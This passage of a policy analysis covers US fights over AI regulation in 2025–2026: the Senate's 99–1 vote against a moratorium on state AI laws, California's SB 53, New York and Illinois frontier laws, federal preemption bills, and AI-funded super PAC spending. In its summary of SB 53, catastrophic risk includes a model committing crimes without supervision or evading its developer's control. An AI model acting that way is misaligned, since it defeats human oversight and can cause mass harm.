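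Arguments about children's safety were effective with both parties, and ARI and Encode relied on them heavily. Neither group's public statements on the moratorium mentioned bioweapons or loss of control. The closest they came was when Encode referred to whistleblower protections and ARI's president, Brad Carson, mentioned "tech transparency measures". Greene was an exception among the politicians. She wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", referring to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, but her main complaint was about states' rights.

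The House text would have blocked child-safety laws as well as laws on frontier AI, so the groups could honestly cite whichever consequence would move their listener. But this meant that they won without persuading many senators that frontier AI needed rules, and perhaps without even trying to.

### Who deserves the credit

Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, written in the week of the vote, gives Encode, ARI and LawAI "a lot of credit" and suggests Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them. The Republican staffers and technology lobbyists who spoke to Nguyen instead credited Davis and the podcaster Steve Bannon. On 30 June the two men spent hours on Bannon's show urging listeners to call their senators, and Davis said 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon said he had also spoken to Blackburn and promised her his audience's support. Her office denied that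 he had talked her out of the deal. Van Beek, whose organisation had lobbied against the moratorium, told Nguyen that events had gone much as Bannon and Davis described.

The 17 governors, 40 state attorneys general and 260 state legislators had all written in opposition before the compromise, which helps explain why Cruz had to bargain. The five-year version still appeared to have enough votes on Monday morning, but Blackburn's reversal that day defeated it. Advocacy groups had been sending LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders while Bannon and Davis lobbied by phone. Cantwell had been cultivating Blackburn since at least 18 June, when the two senators held an online discussion with their states' attorneys general.

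Blackburn's own explanation fits more than one of these accounts. She said the text could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Her worry about children and creators matches LawAI's analysis, and her worry about conservatives matches what Davis was saying. She had also hoped the deal would persuade Cruz to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, and she may have decided that it required her to concede too much.

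Greene's threat mattered less than it seemed to at the time. She had said she would vote against the whole bill if it returned to the House with the moratorium in it. The House had first passed the bill by one vote, so her defection looked like enough to defeat it. But the House passed the final version 218–214, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. If Greene alone had switched, it would still have passed 217–215. Nobody could have known that on 30 June, and her threat gave nervous Republicans another reason to drop the provision.

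Trump's silence probably helped too. Cruz said the president had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Trump never endorsed it in public. Davis says he urged the president to stay neutral. According to Nguyen, Republicans were expecting a supportive statement at one in the morning, and when none came they had no political cover for an unpopular vote.

The safety groups can fairly claim to have helped build the opposition and to have spread a legal argument when it mattered. They cannot show that they were decisive, and their allies were mostly worried about other things. Transformer guessed that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, like California's SB 1047, would have passed. Blackburn's deal supports that guess, since it exempted the subjects she cared about and would have frozen state laws on frontier AI for five years. TechNet, a trade group whose members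 include OpenAI, Google and Meta, had asked the administration for a similarly narrow pause, on state laws about developing frontier models, until national standards were in place. The moratorium's backers instead targeted every state AI law at once, which gave ARI and Encode allies they might not have had against a narrower bill.

### What 99–1 meant

Carson concluded from the result that freezing state laws "without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter". In its statement on the vote, ARI mentioned opposition from both parties but did not compare them. Chris MacKenzie, ARI's communications chief, later told Woolf that Hawley had been among the first lawmakers to want the proposal burned "to the ground". MacKenzie also described a "unique bipartisan activation" in Congress and thought Congress could now pass meaningful safeguards.

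The vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. When Cruz saw that he had lost, he proposed adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of who supported it. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, as Axios (2025) reported, and Cruz then voted to strike his own provision. He said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had stood by it. By late Monday evening, reporters had named only eight Republican senators as opponents or doubters, yet 52 Republicans voted to strike. If that morning's vote counts were right, most of the other 44 had been willing to accept the moratorium and saw no point in defending it once it was sure to fail. The one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the whole budget bill.

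Voting to strike the moratorium did not commit anyone to federal safety rules either. Paul objected to federal overreach, which would also be a reason to vote against a national AI regulator. Guffey said the last thing he wanted was to "stifle innovation". Paxton was open only to limited federal guardrails on national security and interstate commerce. Even Blackburn did not object to preemption in principle. She wanted states to keep their powers until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy, and she did not ask for legislation on catastrophic risk.

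## State laws, new federal bills and the 2026 elections

Eight days after the US Senate removed the moratorium, Encode and the Secure AI Project were promoting a California bill of the kind the moratorium would have blocked.

### SB 53 and what its backers gave up

On 9 July 2025 Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator behind SB 1047, announced amendments that made SB 53 a transparency bill for frontier AI. The amendments drew on a report from an expert group that Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the bill and presented it as modest. Encode AI (2025) called the approach "trust-but-verify". Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the bill would write the big companies' voluntary commitments into law. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said it would provide "visibility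 into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure".

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a near-final version of the bill. The bill's main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, but each company decides which precautions are good enough. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by evading its developer's control. Developers must report critical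 safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

By then, amendments meant to satisfy opponents had removed the bill's whistleblower protection for contractors and its requirement for independent audits from 2030, the main provision behind the "verify" in Encode's slogan. Companies would now send a state office confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they use only internally, instead of publishing the assessments. The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the full rules.

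These concessions won the sponsors Newsom's signature but not the trade associations' support. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it in September, and TechNet wanted further changes, though some of these positions may have predated the last round of cuts. The early votes do not show how Republicans felt about frontier rules, because the state Senate passed the bill 37–0 before Wiener added them.

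New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, co-written by Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state Assembly. As passed, it required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is closer to California's law. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). In July 2026, Illinois went further than either state with the first law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

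### ARI's case against a national SB 53

Success in California created a new risk for the groups, because Congress could copy the state's law, SB 53, and forbid anything stronger. In November 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation called SB 53 a good first step on transparency but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework".

ARI complained first that nobody would routinely check whether companies kept their promises, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. It also objected that the promises could be empty. A company could comply by publishing a framework that said, in effect, that it did almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thought them unimportant. It could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new policy. ARI added that SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic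 risk it found in a model already on the market.

The other two objections applied particularly to federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily revisit a subject, while Congress may take years to revise a statute that everyone agrees is out of date. ARI therefore wanted an agency that could change which models and developers a federal law covered. It also wanted federal experts to have legal authority to act in an emergency.

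ARI was now asking for much more than it had in its first campaign, which was for a voluntary testing institute. It wanted the compulsory audits and emergency powers in CAIP's model bill, but not the permits. ARI also wrote openly about biological weapons and loss of control, which it had left out of its public case against the moratorium.

ARI's position is compatible with Encode's pride in SB 53 because a weak state law leaves Illinois free to require audits. If a federal law with the same text overrode state law, no state could require more than that text does.

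### Preemption returns

Republicans were already trying again to override state laws, this time through the annual defence bill. They removed the provision after opposition, including from within their own party. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* lists the priorities of ARI and like-minded groups at the time as protecting children, stopping AI from "supercharging" crime, countering threats to national security and getting ahead of "long-term frontier-model risks". Some Republicans wanted a compromise that would spare state laws on children and fraud. Such a deal would have met the groups' most popular priorities but still allowed state laws on frontier models to be overridden.

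On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The administration also directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Even so, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were "increasingly" regulating AI six months after the order.

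In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Republicans could not agree on what that meant. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* found them divided over children's online safety, copyright and data centres. Josh Hawley wanted to ban AI chatbots for minors and considered a court verdict against Meta and YouTube hugely significant. Kat Cammack, a Florida congresswoman, played down the verdict. These splits gave the safety groups possible Republican allies, but none of them was about catastrophic risk.

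### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

The most serious federal proposal came from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who released a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. The draft reused SB 53's revenue threshold and its 50-person and $1 billion thresholds for a catastrophe, but set much larger penalties, of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

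The draft would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, license private auditors. Each large developer would have to hire one and give it enough access to company material. According to a summary from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the auditors would check whether a company was following its framework and whether the framework was adequate. As written, this addressed ARI's first two objections to SB 53.

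In return, states would lose the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still enforce laws on how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

ARI decided that the rest of the draft did not justify preemption. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling". ARI was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Later that month, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, organised a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers opposing the draft's preemption clause, according to coverage collected in ARI's *In the News*. The Alliance's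 chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, also opposed preemption, but he praised the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to loss of control.

Trahan was a sensible target because Obernolte needed Democratic support to call his bill bipartisan. But the campaign also attacked one of the few Democrats offering Republicans a deal that included mandatory audits.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* reports that this narrowed a draft critics had found too broad, and that the new bill would also give the federal government some authority over pausing AI development. The change was a clear improvement for states that wanted to protect children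 or consumers. It did much less for Encode and the Secure AI Project, because those three areas are the main subjects of SB 53.

ARI released an AI governance framework on 10 August, and a month later it announced new staff to help state lawmakers with AI bills in all 50 states. Carson said "the state arena can no longer be treated as a secondary front" because industry was investing heavily there. The Secure AI Project had been working on that assumption for longer. ARI's move also prepared it for either outcome in Congress, since a federal law with weak preemption would leave most decisions to the states.

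On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill with floor preemption, which would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws survive. That would remove Carson's central objection. The full text had not been published by the end of the month, and its wording will matter because a court may have to decide which of two different laws is more protective.

Industry has reason to dislike the change, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state laws as well as federal law. A floor might therefore leave them with the patchwork that preemption was supposed to remove. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that full preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would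 adopt AI.

ARI's campaign may have helped change Trahan's stance. The elections on 3 November may have helped too. They gave Democrats the House and a much stronger bargaining position 16 days before the summary appeared.

### Public First and the money in the midterms

By then Carson was also running Public First, an election operation formed to oppose a network of super PACs called Leading the Future. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.) Leading the Future, backed by the president of OpenAI and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had launched in August 2025 to support light regulation and a single set of national rules, and Public First followed within months.

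Public First has three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. The third works with both parties. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a tracker of technology money in politics, lists one affiliated organisation for all three, the nonprofit Public First Action. ARI is a separate organisation, but Carson is its president, so a member of Congress who meets him is also meeting someone who can spend millions in an election.

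ARI refuses corporate money, while Public First Action has accepted $20 million from Anthropic and does not have to name its other donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its gift for elections. That condition has limited effect, because a large gift for other work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five of its staff also gave about $3.2 million directly to the super PACs.

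Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, but Citation Needed counted only $23.3 million in election spending, across 14 races. About two thirds of that supported Democrats, mostly because Public First spent $13.2 million on Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. In the other races it spent about $6.5 million supporting Republicans and $2.4 million supporting Democrats. Most of its spending against Republicans was in a Florida race where it backed another Republican. The count misses some later spending, including most of the $600,000 that White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports was spent against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican.

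Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote for light regulation. It was not an endorsement of Public First either. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

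The November results were mixed. Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who supports AI regulation. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican whom Public First had helped in his primary, kept his Senate seat. Public First had also spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, who lost in a district his party had redrawn to favour itself. Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but most of the Republicans either network had backed in the closest races lost.

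A count of winners would be a poor measure of Public First's influence, because a super PAC can raise its total by backing candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI networks mostly avoided close contests in the autumn. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

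### Does paying for both parties keep an issue nonpartisan?

A Republican who votes for mandatory audits risks facing an opponent with millions of dollars from Leading the Future. The argument for Public First is that a rival fund that will defend both Republicans and Democrats makes that vote less risky. Public First's organisers told Axios that their fundraising had grown because donors were angry at attacks on candidates who favoured regulation.

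Critics object to the method and to the source of the money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) places Anthropic in a small group, with OpenAI and the two companies' wealthy allies, spending to "buy political influence". It counts more than $180 million from this group and says the group is repeating what the cryptocurrency industry did. Others suspect that Anthropic wants rules that suit its own business. Anthropic would have to obey those rules too, and a $1 million fine is no great burden for it or its largest competitors, but a company that already publishes safety frameworks would have to change less than one that does not.

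The comparison with cryptocurrency is awkward for Public First because Fairshake also supports candidates in both parties. Companies have long given to both sides to have allies whoever wins, so such giving is poor evidence that a cause is nonpartisan. Public First's spending outside Manhattan suggests a real effort to find Republicans to support. But its largest expenditure by far supported a Democrat, and its clearest success in November was the defeat of a Republican incumbent. A Republican staffer could reasonably remember those two facts better than the totals.

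### The party divide in Congress

A June 2026 survey for NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, found members of Congress largely divided by party on AI, in contrast to the "unique bipartisan activation" that ARI's communications chief had described after the 99–1 vote. Anusha Mathur, an assistant editor at NOTUS Perspectives, used members' public statements and bills on AI to classify them as generally positive towards it, generally critical or mixed. She rated nearly 70 per cent of Republicans as positive and nearly 60 per cent of Democrats as critical. Fewer than 15 per cent in each party took the opposite view.

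Mathur found enough material to place 256 members, slightly under half of Congress. (The article's party figures, 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, add up to 255.) She emailed members to ask whether they agreed with their labels, interviewed ten, received statements from 38 more and changed some labels. She called the method "inherently subjective". She moved about a dozen Democrats out of the critical group, many after anxious messages from their press staff. Without those changes, the critical share of Democrats would have been close to 70 per cent, nearly the reverse of the Republican figure. The count leaves out members who had said little about AI, and they may have weaker views.

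The larger problem is that the survey measured attitudes to AI in general. It could count a senator as positive for wanting faster permits for data centres, or as critical for worrying about privacy, even if that senator had no opinion on audits of frontier models. Someone can also be enthusiastic about AI and still want to stop it from helping terrorists. None of the Republicans who spoke to Mathur opposed all regulation.

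Republicans and Democrats still cooperated on some bills in this period, including the FRONTIER Act. In July, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, were preparing a bill that would make companies shut down or slow their AI systems if the Department of Homeland Security ordered it. Two years earlier, Lieu had said that fear alone was not enough reason to legislate.

Both accounts can be accurate, because the safety groups work with the members who are willing to meet them, write letters and sponsor bills, and both parties have such members. Going by Mathur's figures, the Republicans among them seem to be unusual in their party. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told her that much of the early bipartisanship "ground to a halt", and blamed Trump's hands-off approach. If he is right, the groups' good relations with individual Republicans cannot make up for the president's opposition.

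Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) and will choose the committee chairs from January. That should help the groups, but they will still need Republicans, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes.

It is also uncertain what Democrats will want to do with their majority. The backlash that helped them was largely about data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. In July ARI had published a poll in which 71 per cent of registered voters favoured stricter rules or limits on building data centres. Democrats disagree about how far to go. When Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to data-centre construction, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called the idea "idiocy".
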